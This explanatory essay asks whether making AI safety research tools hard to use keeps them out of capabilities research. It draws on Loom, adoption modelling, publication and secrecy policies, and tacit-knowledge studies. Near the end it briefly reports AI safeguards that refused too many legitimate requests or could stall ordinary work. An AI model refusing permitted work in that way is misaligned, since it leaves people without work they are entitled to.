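# Does Being Hard to Use Keep AI Safety Research Tools out of Capabilities Work?

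## The claim and the terms it needs

AI safety research is the effort to understand, test and control AI systems so that they do what people want. Safety researchers write a lot of software for their own use, and much of it could also help people trying to make AI more powerful. Some safety researchers have hoped that the difficulty of using their tools would limit this problem, because other people might not bother to learn a tool that takes skill and patience.

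Suppose a researcher builds a program that helps people think faster about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The program is powerful but awkward to use. It has almost no manual, and a newcomer needs some weeks of practice before it is worth the effort. An engineer at a company that trains large language models hears about it. Will the engineer put in those weeks? If not, will a colleague do it next year, write an easier version, or have a language model work out how to use it?

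### Safety tools and capabilities work

A safety research tool is software or a method built to help people understand, test or align AI systems. TransformerLens, for example, is a free software library for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A user loads an open language model, gives it some text, and gets back its predictions and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. The user can then delete or replace some of those numbers while the model runs and see what changes. If deleting one component's activations damages the model's grammar but not its arithmetic, that component is probably involved in grammar.

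An evaluation framework is software for testing what a model can do. One of the best known is *Inspect*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released as open source in May 2024. According to its documentation, a test consists of a dataset of questions with target answers, one or more "solvers" that put the questions to the model, and a scorer that grades the model's answers. In the worked example, the model reads short stories in which people come and go while somebody moves an object, and it has to say where a character will look for the object.

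Research-assistance interfaces are meant to support the researcher's own thinking. In *Pantheon Interface*, a 2024 experiment, the user types thoughts one at a time, and AI characters called daemons read them and interject with comments and questions.

Most builders of such tools want them to be easy to use, so relying on difficulty as a safeguard goes against the field's usual practice. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the AI company Anthropic because the open tools of the time frustrated him, and he wanted people outside the big laboratories to be able to enter the field. AISI likewise hopes to lower the barrier for other evaluators, and more than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. Nakauchi (2026) notes in *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* that analysing a model's activations required advanced expertise before the tools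 matured.

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems more powerful. It can be hard to separate from safety work. For example, the ready-made tests that accompany Inspect cover coding, reasoning and knowledge, among other things, and a company trying to improve its model wants to measure those too. The hope that difficulty of use will keep safety tools out of capabilities work comes largely from *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023). Kees and Janus defined capabilities research as work that directly improves AI systems and so brings more powerful autonomous agents closer. They acknowledged that people disagree about what counts, and suggested judging a piece of research in practice by whether it shortens the time left to solve alignment.

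That test explains why some people want to keep the two kinds of work apart. Kees and Janus expected that, unless people coordinate to prevent it, autonomous AI systems will eventually take control of the long-term future away from humanity. They wanted to get as much useful thinking done as possible before then. Roughly, the amount of alignment research done is its speed multiplied by the time available. If a new tool makes alignment research *s* times faster and capabilities work *c* times faster, and if capabilities work alone sets the deadline, the total changes by a factor of *s*/*c*. A tool that doubles both speeds leaves the total unchanged, while one that doubles the speed of alignment research and speeds up capabilities work by a fifth raises the total by about two thirds. This calculation leaves out a great deal, including whether faster thinking on alignment leads to solutions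 at all, but it shows why someone with this worry cares about who uses a tool as well as how good it is.

Not everyone shares this worry. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, calls for interpretability methods with a clear path from analyzing a model to improving it. A reader who agrees would see a capabilities team adopting an interpretability tool as a success rather than something to prevent.

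### The *Cyborgism* proposal and Loom

Nicholas Kees and the writer known as Janus published their post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. At the time, a common plan for speeding up alignment research was to train AI systems as automated research assistants. Kees and Janus thought this was dangerous because the traits that language models lacked as assistants (steady goals, long-term coherence and a grasp of present facts) were also the ones they would need to become powerful autonomous agents. Adding those traits would therefore be capabilities work, even if it was called alignment research. They proposed leaving the model as it was and training people instead. They used "cyborg" to mean a person who operates a language model through specialised tools, has a good intuition for its behaviour, and directs all of the work.

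Loom was their model for such a tool. It lets a user explore different ways a language model could continue a passage. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats, so two runs from the same opening usually drift apart within a sentence or two. Loom keeps many runs, where an ordinary chat window shows only one, and arranges them as a tree. Each node holds a stretch of text, and each branch from it is a different continuation. The user can jump to any node, generate more continuations from there, edit the text, and cut off branches that have gone wrong.

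Janus described the working routine in an appendix to the post. The operator generates a batch of continuations, on average fewer than five but occasionally a hundred or more, picks one, follows it for at most a paragraph, and generates again. Janus wrote little by hand, sometimes half a sentence or a single word, and steered mainly by choosing. Choosing gives the operator more control than one might expect, because picking one of five continuations twenty times in a row selects one path out of about 95 trillion.

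The hard part is knowing which branch to pick. Janus spent hours a day for about six months with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The results were chaotic for the first month or two. Janus's largest tree eventually grew to about 10,000 pages. By Janus's own account, GPT-3 was still too weak to help much directly with alignment research, and the benefit was mostly a better sense of how language models behave. This is one enthusiast's testimony, and much of the evidence for the approach was anecdotal, according to the post itself.

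The program itself was also hard to use. In *loom*, the public code repository, socketteer warned that the program was "unstable and poorly documented". The instructions have the user set up a Python environment and launch the program from the command line, and they list about seventy keyboard and mouse commands. Good documentation and a proper installer would remove most of this difficulty, but they would not teach anyone to steer GPT-3. This affects how long a tool stays hard to use, because a competent programmer can tidy up an interface in days or weeks, while Janus needed months of daily practice to develop a feel for the model's behaviour.

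Loom's awkwardness also doesn't look like a deliberate defence. According to the repository, it results from active development, and the repository includes a demonstration. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, had built and tested a similar tree-shaped GPT-3 writing interface, and they regarded difficulty as a defect. They argued that a branching story contains so much text that, without an intuitive design, the writer feels overwhelmed and cannot take advantage of the interface. They tried their prototypes on only five users, but one of their observations is relevant to any attempt to use friction on purpose. When the interface made it easy to generate text but hard to edit or rearrange it, people kept using it but became passive and took whatever the model gave them.

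Janus, too, listed tools with less overhead among the things most worth building. In the post, Kees and Janus discuss difficulty as a possible protection only when they turn to what could go wrong. The approach might fail to speed up alignment research. It might lead directly to capabilities work, because making a model more useful often means making it more of an agent, and because records of how skilled people steer a model would be tempting material for automating the steering. Or capabilities researchers might adopt the tools and speed up their own work. Kees and Janus called this last danger "the weakest link" and said that it worried them most. They saw some hope in the fact that capabilities work relies on quick experiments while alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, though they noted that this is less true of mechanistic interpretability. They still expected by default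 that anything they built would have uses in both kinds of research.

They suggested "soft barriers" to keep the tools mainly within the alignment community, such as refraining from public demonstrations and avoiding "plug and play" systems that are useful right out of the box. They doubted that these could work well without also slowing the research the barriers were meant to protect. If the barriers weren't enough, the next step would be to close the source code of significant parts of the work and restrict access to new tools. The step after that would be to abandon a line of research, or the whole project.

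Kees and Janus suggested holding back publicity and polish. Their proposal led to a stronger, hopeful claim that a tool like Loom will sort its users without anyone controlling access, as long as it is left as hard to use as it naturally is.

### Friction, barriers and kinds of knowledge

*Usability friction* is the time, skill and effort a person needs before a tool becomes useful to them. It depends on the person as much as on the tool. Loom's seventy commands are harder for a novelist than for a programmer, but the programmer may find it harder to learn to judge which branch of a story is worth following.

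A *soft barrier* is anything that discourages use without preventing it. Friction can be a soft barrier, and so can a lack of publicity. A tool that nobody demonstrates in public may be easy to use for anyone who hears of it, in which case the barrier lasts only as long as the tool stays obscure. *Access control* prevents use through closed code, permissions or sharing by invitation only. Outsiders can decide for themselves whether to get past a soft barrier, but under access control the builder decides who gets in. A tool under access control can still be easy to use.

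How long friction lasts depends largely on the kind of knowledge a tool requires. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) takes two definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design. *Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store, copy and pass it on in a document. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can. People acquire it by practice or from somebody who already has it, usually in person. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Janus used the term "tacit knowledge" for the skill of steering GPT-3 toward a precise target, and expected the skill to carry over to stronger models.

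The "perhaps" in that definition covers two situations. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. Carrigan describes engineers in Iran's nuclear programme who had ample written information about their equipment but kept losing machines until they traced the failures to a small habit of the technicians who assembled them. Finding the cause took trial and error and probably some weeks, but afterwards anyone could have stated the remedy in one sentence. Other skills are hard to put into words even when the people who have them try hard to explain them. A good tutorial would end Loom's difficulty if it was mostly of the first kind, but would get a newcomer only part of the way if it lay in a trained feel for the model's behaviour.

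### Two routes for spillover

*Spillover* is the use of a safety tool, or of an insight gained with it, in capabilities work. In tool spillover, capabilities researchers adopt the software or method itself, as when the engineer from the opening example installs the awkward program and learns to run it. Usability friction directly affects this route, since the engineer has to spend as many weeks on the tool as everyone else or find a way around the difficulty.

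Insight spillover does not require a capabilities team to adopt the tool. A safety researcher can learn something with it and publish the finding or mention it to a friend, and the team can then use the finding. For example, long practice with GPT-3 led Janus to write in 2020 about chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and about why it works. The field at large did not recognise the technique's value until two years later. Discovering the technique took months of practice, but one sentence is enough to explain it, and anyone can apply it the same afternoon. The case does not show that the idea spread from Janus's notes to the laboratories, because other heavy users of GPT-3 had noticed it as well.

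Friction can still slow insight spillover a little, but only because safety researchers make fewer discoveries when fewer of them use the tool. Once a finding is published, capabilities researchers can use it no matter how hard the original tool is to use, so only a decision about what to publish can keep it from them. This second route would stay open even if no capabilities researcher ever used the tool.

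A direct test of the claim would release one tool in an easy version and a hard version, then count how many safety researchers and how many capabilities researchers adopt each. Kees and Janus reported no such test, only what they called "thoughts and intuitions", and it seems that nobody has run one since. The evidence therefore has to come from studies of how difficult techniques and software spread, the record of safety methods such as Loom after release, and the histories of nuclear and biological weapons programmes, where governments tried hard to keep skills from spreading. Trials of AI help for unskilled people and tests of AI agents (language models that plan, write and run code, and use other software to finish a task) are relevant to whether a tool that is hard for a person stays hard once a model can operate it.

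## Why difficulty might or might not select the right users

A simple model of how people decide whether to learn a tool shows what the hopeful claim takes for granted.

### A model of adoption

Suppose that people take up a tool if it will save them more time over the next year than it takes to learn. Let *c* be the learning cost in hours. (In the earlier calculation the same letter stood for the speed of capabilities work.) People differ in how much they stand to gain, so let the yearly saving within a group *g* range evenly from zero, for someone with no use for the tool, up to a maximum of *B_g* hours. Everyone whose saving exceeds *c* adopts the tool, which gives

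adopting share of group *g* = max(0, 1 − *c*/*B_g*)

If the tool takes 150 hours to learn and the most anyone in a group could save is 200 hours, only the quarter with the most to gain will learn it. The "max" stops the share from falling below zero when the tool takes more hours to learn than anyone could save.

The table applies this to 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers. The tool can save each safety researcher up to 400 hours a year, because it suits their work, and each capabilities researcher up to 200. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

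| Learning cost | Safety researchers who adopt | Capabilities researchers who adopt | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 950 | 18,000 | 1.06 |
| 150 hours | 625 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 200 hours | 500 | 0 | unlimited |

*Selectivity* is the share of intended users who adopt a tool divided by the share of unintended users who do. When the tool takes 20 hours to learn, almost everyone in both groups adopts it, so selectivity is barely above 1. At 150 hours, a safety researcher is two and a half times as likely to adopt it as a capabilities researcher, but capabilities users still outnumber safety users by eight to one. At 200 hours, no capabilities researcher gains from adopting it, while half of the safety researchers still do. If the hopeful claim is right, real tools resemble the 200-hour case in the last row.

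Making the tool harder to learn reduces the time it saves safety researchers. Raising the learning time from 20 hours to 200 cuts the number of safety users by a little under half, and each remaining user spends 200 hours learning the tool. After subtracting learning time, the group's total saving in the first year falls from about 180,000 hours to 50,000. If learning took more than 400 hours, nobody would adopt the tool.

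Someone who mainly fears faster capabilities work might accept that loss. By the earlier reasoning, this person would judge the tool by how much it speeds up alignment research relative to capabilities research. Suppose that everyone works 2,000 hours a year and spends the saved hours on more research. In the first year, the easy version adds about 9% to alignment work and 4% to capabilities work, a ratio of 1.048. The hard version adds 2.5% to alignment work and nothing to capabilities work, a ratio of 1.025, so the easy version is better even by this person's standard. In the second year, no one spends time learning the tool. The ratio for the easy version stays at 1.048, and the ratio for the hard version rises to 1.075. Over the two years, the versions are about equal. In this example, then, difficulty takes up safety researchers' time at the start, and the hard version is better overall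 only if capabilities researchers stay away for more than about two years.

### Where the selection fails

All of this assumes that safety researchers have more to gain. If the maximum saving is 200 hours in both groups, the same share of each group adopts the tool however long it takes to learn, so selectivity stays at 1. A tool that takes 150 hours to learn would then attract 250 safety researchers and 5,000 capabilities researchers. If capabilities researchers have more to gain, difficulty selects the wrong people. With the two groups' original maximums swapped, the same tool would attract a quarter of the safety researchers and 62.5% of the capabilities researchers.

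Skill has the same effect as benefit. Many capabilities researchers write software all day, and they may learn a badly documented program faster than a philosopher. If, with the original numbers, they learn in 75 hours what takes a safety researcher 150, they adopt at 62.5%, the same rate as safety researchers, and the selectivity of 2.5 disappears.

In the model, everyone also learns the tool alone, which is not how companies work. In a team of 50, one person can spend the 200 hours learning it and then write a guide or a simpler interface for the rest. That averages four hours per person, at which point 98% of the team adopts the tool. If every capabilities researcher belonged to such a team, the tool would go from no capabilities users to 19,600. Smaller teams could benefit too. The average capabilities researcher in the example could save 100 hours a year, so a team of three would save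 300 hours in the first year, more than the 200 that one of them spent.

Sharing of this kind works best for explicit knowledge. An intuition built through practice, like Janus's for GPT-3, is harder to pass on, although a company could have one practised operator use the tool for everyone else. Research on "sticky information" and "absorptive capacity" addresses how often organisations manage to take in difficult knowledge from outside.

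People without such a colleague can get the same help from an AI. If the AI cuts the learning time from 200 hours to 40, the number of safety users rises from 500 to 900 and the number of capabilities users from zero to 16,000. Even expert programmers could rarely justify the time it took to read and change the code of the tools they used, but Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on open-source software, thinks language models have changed this. Several times a day, Willison asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to fetch a project's code and explain how part of it works. One person's habit is little evidence of how large the effect is, but the same request would work on a badly documented safety tool.

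None of these variations changed anyone's aims. The formula includes what people gain from the tool and how long they take to learn it, but not what they intend to do with it. Difficulty can therefore separate safety researchers from capabilities researchers only if the two groups differ in benefit or skill, and whether they do depends on the tool.

### Useful tools are harder to protect

The model adds a reason for Kees and Janus's doubts about soft barriers. In *Cyborgism*, they expected a "strong inverse relationship" between how well such barriers work and how much the methods behind them speed up research. One reason for this relationship is that a better tool is usually better for everyone.

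Suppose the builder improves the tool so that it saves each person twice as much time, up to 800 hours for safety researchers and 400 for capabilities researchers. Requiring 200 hours of learning used to keep out every capabilities researcher, but now 10,000 of them would learn the tool, and the builder would have to make it twice as hard to keep them out again. The same happens without any improvement if people count the time they expect to save over two years. This weakens the case for relying on difficulty, because in the example the barrier needed about two years to make up for the trouble it caused safety researchers. If people expect the tool to be useful for that long, half of the capabilities researchers will find it worth learning.

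Kees and Janus took some hope from alignment research being wordier and more philosophical than capabilities research. In the model's terms, they were suggesting that a tool for thinking and writing would have a much higher maximum benefit for alignment researchers. But they also thought that capabilities researchers mostly make progress by trying things until something works, without much understanding of why. People who have got so far this way might gain a great deal from a tool that helps them think. Kees and Janus also mentioned the view that good alignment research should eventually look more like capabilities research, in which case the difference would shrink as the field matured.

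Much safety work already looks like that. People who use TransformerLens or Inspect write code, run models and measure the results. Capabilities researchers do much the same, so for tools like these the assumption of equal benefits seems closer to the truth than 400 hours against 200. Kees and Janus made an exception for mechanistic interpretability, and if evaluations are added, it covers a large part of what safety researchers now build software for. Their reply is still reasonable for tools like Loom or Pantheon, where the product is a train of thought, but even there it doesn't address insight spillover.

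### The dispute over open release

Some people who build tools of this kind think it is safest to give them to everyone. The LessWrong user AtillaYasar argued for this in *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*. The tool was a workspace for reading and writing with a language model, where the user can combine blocks of text into prompts and write code to handle the answers.

AtillaYasar's first argument is the one from *Cyborgism*, with the addition that capabilities researchers already have good coding tools. The second argument is new. A language model can do more for a person with a good interface than with a bad one, so when the familiar interfaces are bad, people underestimate the model. AtillaYasar called the result "discourse lag" and wrote it as a formula:

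discourse lag = model capability × (amplification by the best possible interface − amplification by the current one)

If interfaces stay the same while models become twice as capable, the lag doubles. Public debate, funding and policy are then based on a weaker technology than the one that exists. AtillaYasar compared the hidden potential to a dam that will eventually burst, because somebody else is bound to build the better interface. He thought it better for people to find out early and have time to coordinate.

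AtillaYasar showed an earlier version to Claude and published its objections. Researchers who see what a model can really do might decide to build something more powerful. A demonstration could speed up both safety and capabilities work. And ignorance might not be the problem, because many people who fully believe that AI could destroy humanity work on capabilities anyway. AtillaYasar could not find a good answer.

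Tamsin Leake replied in the comments and leaned the same way as Claude's objections. Leake thought, with some uncertainty, that more people would react to powerful AI by trying to build it than by becoming afraid of it, and said that a single strong builder would be enough to kill everyone. Leake accepted that a surge of people trying to build it would come eventually, but wanted to delay it because Leake thought the world had to be saved before then. For the same reason, Leake opposed making language model assistants widely available, and criticised OpenAI less for building its GPT models than for turning them into a popular product.

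Leake also argued that if nobody advertises how powerful AI is, the people who know will mostly be those who thought hard about it on their own, and that such people are more likely to act reasonably. This is close to the hope that difficulty selects the right users, and it would supply the link between effort and intention that the adoption model lacks. The argument may hold for the general public, but it seems much weaker for professional capabilities researchers, who think hard about AI for a living and are the people a safety researcher would most want to keep away from the tool.

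The exchange partly changed AtillaYasar's mind. AtillaYasar accepted that good tools let people experiment, and that experiments can lead unpredictably to large advances in AI. The example was chain-of-thought prompting, which OpenAI built into the training of its o1 model about four years after the technique was discovered. AtillaYasar still wanted to know how much a powerful interface helps each kind of research, but now thought that a tool should favour alignment overwhelmingly before its builder releases it, a standard that a selectivity of 2.5 would hardly meet.

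In AtillaYasar's formula, the gap between the best interface and the current one measures both how badly people underestimate a model and how much extra power a good interface would give its users. A working public tool that corrects the underestimate therefore also provides the extra power. A demonstration or a written account might do more to correct the underestimate than to provide the power, although Leake's objection applies to those as well.

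The draft also explains why hard tools are so common. AtillaYasar would have had to test, document and probably rewrite much of the program before releasing it, and did not feel like it. Leaving a tool hard to use saves its builder that work, which makes it tempting to believe that the difficulty is useful.

### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument in 2023, about findings as well as tools. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, thought publishing a result was good as long as it did not help capabilities more than alignment. Publishing brings academics into a small field, and mechanistic interpretability suits ordinary conferences better than more speculative safety work does. The argument against publishing is that people who understand how a network works will find it easier to improve.

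Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few capability gains that had come from interpretability. Most gains had come from general insights and trial and error. This only partly reassured them, because they thought interpretability's potential to help capabilities is roughly proportional to its usefulness for alignment. The lack of harm so far might only mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to help much with either. They also warned that a few publishing decisions will probably account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

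They recommended deciding case by case. Researchers would at first show work with high potential for capabilities only to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. Between these extremes there are many ways to make something public, and they reach very different audiences. A post on LessWrong usually has few readers, a large share of whom care about alignment, but a popular Twitter thread can spread it much further, so an author can't count on it staying obscure.

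They also asked other researchers for their views. Neel Nanda, who built TransformerLens, thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing whether to publish, since work that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. Nanda also thought that newcomers worry about this far too much. Another respondent thought that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone with that understanding would probably find large capability improvements too. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Nanda was talking mainly about interpretability as it stood and the other respondent about what it would have to become.

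In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supported interpretability research and did not think it was close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought that growing the field was important and that secrecy would get in the way. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would come across serious capability improvements before it solved alignment, and would have to go private before that point. He wanted a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Such a network would select people by what they promise to do, which making a tool hard to learn cannot do.

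The commenter 1a3orn thought that Soares underestimated the harm of secrecy. A small closed group can perhaps find the answer if interpretability depends on one big insight, but secrecy does much more harm if success depends on an excellent software package that everyone uses, because software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years in return for a world where everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does.

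That objection applies to difficulty at least as much as to secrecy. The tool's benefit is fixed in the adoption model, but a tool with few users also has few people to improve it, and Inspect would hardly have attracted so many contributors if it had taken months to learn. Difficulty therefore seems a poor strategy whether progress depends on insights or on good tools that many people use. People can use an insight without using the tool that produced it, and making a good tool hard to use limits how many people benefit from it.

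Another reader of Soares's post argued that the researchers who respond to appeals for voluntary restraint are those who already worry about alignment, so the fastest AI development may be left to people who worry less.

### What organisations do in practice

Loom has had both kinds of barrier. In the discussion under *Cyborgism*, a reader who had tried the program found it fun but at times frustrating, and suggested a video demonstration. The reader received a video and an explanation that the public version was old and difficult to use, while the newer ones were proprietary or not publicly accessible. Anyone interested could ask for access to the newer versions by private message, and a person would decide whether to grant it.

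The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on the theory of alignment, went much further in 2018, when Soares was its executive director. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) set out a policy of keeping most results inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI's research was already very difficult to use. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using its theories, and that even people who had read its papers often misunderstood them badly. If this difficulty had been enough to keep the research out of capabilities work, MIRI would have had little reason to withhold any of it.

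Soares worried about what an idea might lead to later, and compared two examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot exceed what the user assumed. This makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, and Soares thought that if alignment theory turned out to be similar, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought that nobody could tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, and that finding out might take many years.

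MIRI's second reason for keeping research private by default was that its researchers reported flinching away from ideas that might help capabilities, and thinking more freely in closed retreats where they knew nothing would get out. Under that default, they could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues first, and assess its danger only before releasing it more widely. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks: more trouble recruiting researchers and raising money, less outside feedback, and the overhead of keeping secrets. Delaying release also leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone else will find it independently.

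Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's decision to withhold research partly because it would produce evidence about the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. Evidence about MIRI's policy is scarce because outsiders cannot see what it kept back. By 2024, readers commenting on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* were discussing the institute's turn toward policy and outreach, but that does not show whether secrecy had helped or hurt its research.

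The alignment company Conjecture tried to turn the same concern into detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only members of listed groups may know about a private one, and a document records who has access to each. New technical or conceptual work that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. A private project can become public only if everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Staff sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job.

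Conjecture's policy even covers some facts that are already public. Employees may not let outsiders know that the company is using, or is interested in using, a published technique for training networks faster, because this would draw attention to the technique. They should also share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible and keep it out of documents. In effect, the company tries to leave some of its knowledge unwritten so that there is less to copy.

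Conjecture used a calculation to justify these rules, which limit who knows what. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently.

A soft barrier can fail if just one person writes an easy version of a difficult tool and shares it. If each of the 20,000 capabilities researchers in the earlier example has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that none of them does is about 14%. Conjecture has to rely on only 30 people, whom it can choose and require to sign an agreement.

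All this secrecy hampers a research group. Conjecture itself estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food", with no value except in being shared. Many organisations therefore look for something between full release and secrecy. They let people use a system on the owner's terms without giving them a copy, which governance researchers call structured access. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first reserve the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a scheme can keep the model easy to use, because OpenAI decides who gets which capabilities. Safeguards still hinder some legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake ordinary work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, and Axios reported that Anthropic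 was loosening the safeguards on its newest models after complaints that an earlier release refused too many legitimate requests.

Developers also adjust how much they publish to the stakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and other cryptographers could learn from both.

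In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models to learn what they could do, which is ordinary safety work, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

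By Conjecture's standard, the announcement is itself a disclosure, since it reveals that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics and that researchers found them while testing AI models. The companies wanted others to move to the new standards quickly, which is hard to ask for without giving a reason. They also did not expect secrecy to last indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that there are laboratories outside the United States, and they now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so that someone without a team of cryptographers cannot simply ask a model to find the next attack.

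## Studies of how difficult techniques and software spread

Researchers who followed real techniques from one laboratory to another found that, contrary to the adoption model, putting in the hours is sometimes not enough to learn a difficult technique alone. In one of the best-known cases, nobody seems to have succeeded using only the published papers, however long they tried.

### The TEA laser

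Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Many laboratories had been trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but no one else had succeeded above about half an atmosphere. The Canadians had been running theirs since 1968 under military secrecy. The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

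In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, two run by the government and five in universities. Collins found them by snowball sampling, asking each laboratory for the names of others. Because this can miss people who work in isolation, Collins also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country (which turned up three laboratories), checked applications to the national research council (four), and searched for papers that cited the original articles (one). All of these laboratories were already on the list. Collins then interviewed the scientists at length, toured their laboratories, and later interviewed the North American groups they had learned from.

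Every laboratory that learned to build a working laser did so through contact with a laboratory that already had one. They visited, telephoned, or took in somebody who had worked there. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved a person moving for a longer period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. Several groups tried to work from written sources alone, including internal reports and unpublished drafts, but none that Collins spoke to succeeded. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser also failed.

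Some of the difficulty was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles contained enough to prove the work had been done but not enough for anyone to repeat it. Scientists who felt they were competing answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. But often the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, a British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

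A laser either works or doesn't, so Collins had an unusually clear test of whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build one. But seven laboratories are too few to give a rate, and the study can't show that contact was indispensable, because they all had someone to telephone. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British and one French group were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. Collins also chose a new experimental technique because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and described the case as not typical of science as a whole.

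People who had the knowledge could choose whom to help, and nearly every laboratory preferred to help those who could offer something in return. Almost all the transfers grew out of an existing connection. In one case, a member of the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the laboratory that had the knowledge. This is some encouragement for people who hope that difficulty will protect safety tools, because if a tool required this sort of knowledge, its users would have a good deal of control over who else could learn it.

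Scientists got help through old friendships and shared training. A scientist at a Scottish university described the Americans who had helped as family, because they had all done their doctorates in the same group under the same supervisor. Safety and capabilities researchers often have similar ties, and a friend who asks for help with a program will probably get it.

The laser also became easier to obtain. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American laboratory that set out to follow the article began by telephoning its authors. By the time Collins published, two or three companies were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

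### Sticky information and absorptive capacity

Eric von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defined the *stickiness* of a piece of information as the extra expense of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Economists had often assumed that this expense was close to zero. If someone receives a program by email and needs three weeks to make it work, those weeks count toward its stickiness, even though sending it was free.

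Tacit knowledge is sticky because people mostly have to learn it by example. Information can also be sticky because there is so much of it and nobody knows which part will matter. In a later study, a physicist told Collins that copying a colleague's gravitational wave detector might depend on how the colleague glued on certain parts, and even on the journal that a technician laid on top of them as a weight. Information can also be hard to transfer because the owner may charge for it or the recipient may lack the background to use it. Von Hippel's example is an artist who wants to make pictures with fractals and receives a program written for mathematicians. Either someone has to adapt the program or the artist has to learn some mathematics.

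The cost of transferring know-how varies widely. Von Hippel cites a study by David Teece of 26 projects in which companies transferred a technology to another country with full cooperation on both sides. Transferring the know-how, excluding machines and blueprints, accounted for 2% to 59% of a project's total cost, and 19% on average. These were industrial projects of the 1970s, so the percentages are a poor guide to software. But the study shows that knowledge can be expensive to transfer even when everyone involved wants to transfer it.

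Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal call a recipient firm's ability to take in technical information from outside its *absorptive capacity*. They argued that this ability is "largely a function of the firm's prior related knowledge", which includes basic skills, a shared vocabulary, and what the firm has learned from its own research, manufacturing and training. Von Hippel mentions similar evidence from agriculture, where little knowledge was borrowed without local research.

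This weakens the case for relying on difficulty to keep capabilities researchers out. An interpretability library is hard for newcomers because it assumes that they can program, know how a transformer (the design behind most language models) is built, and can tell a surprising result from a bug. Capabilities researchers learned most of this in the same courses and jobs as safety researchers, so the library is hardly any more difficult for them to learn.

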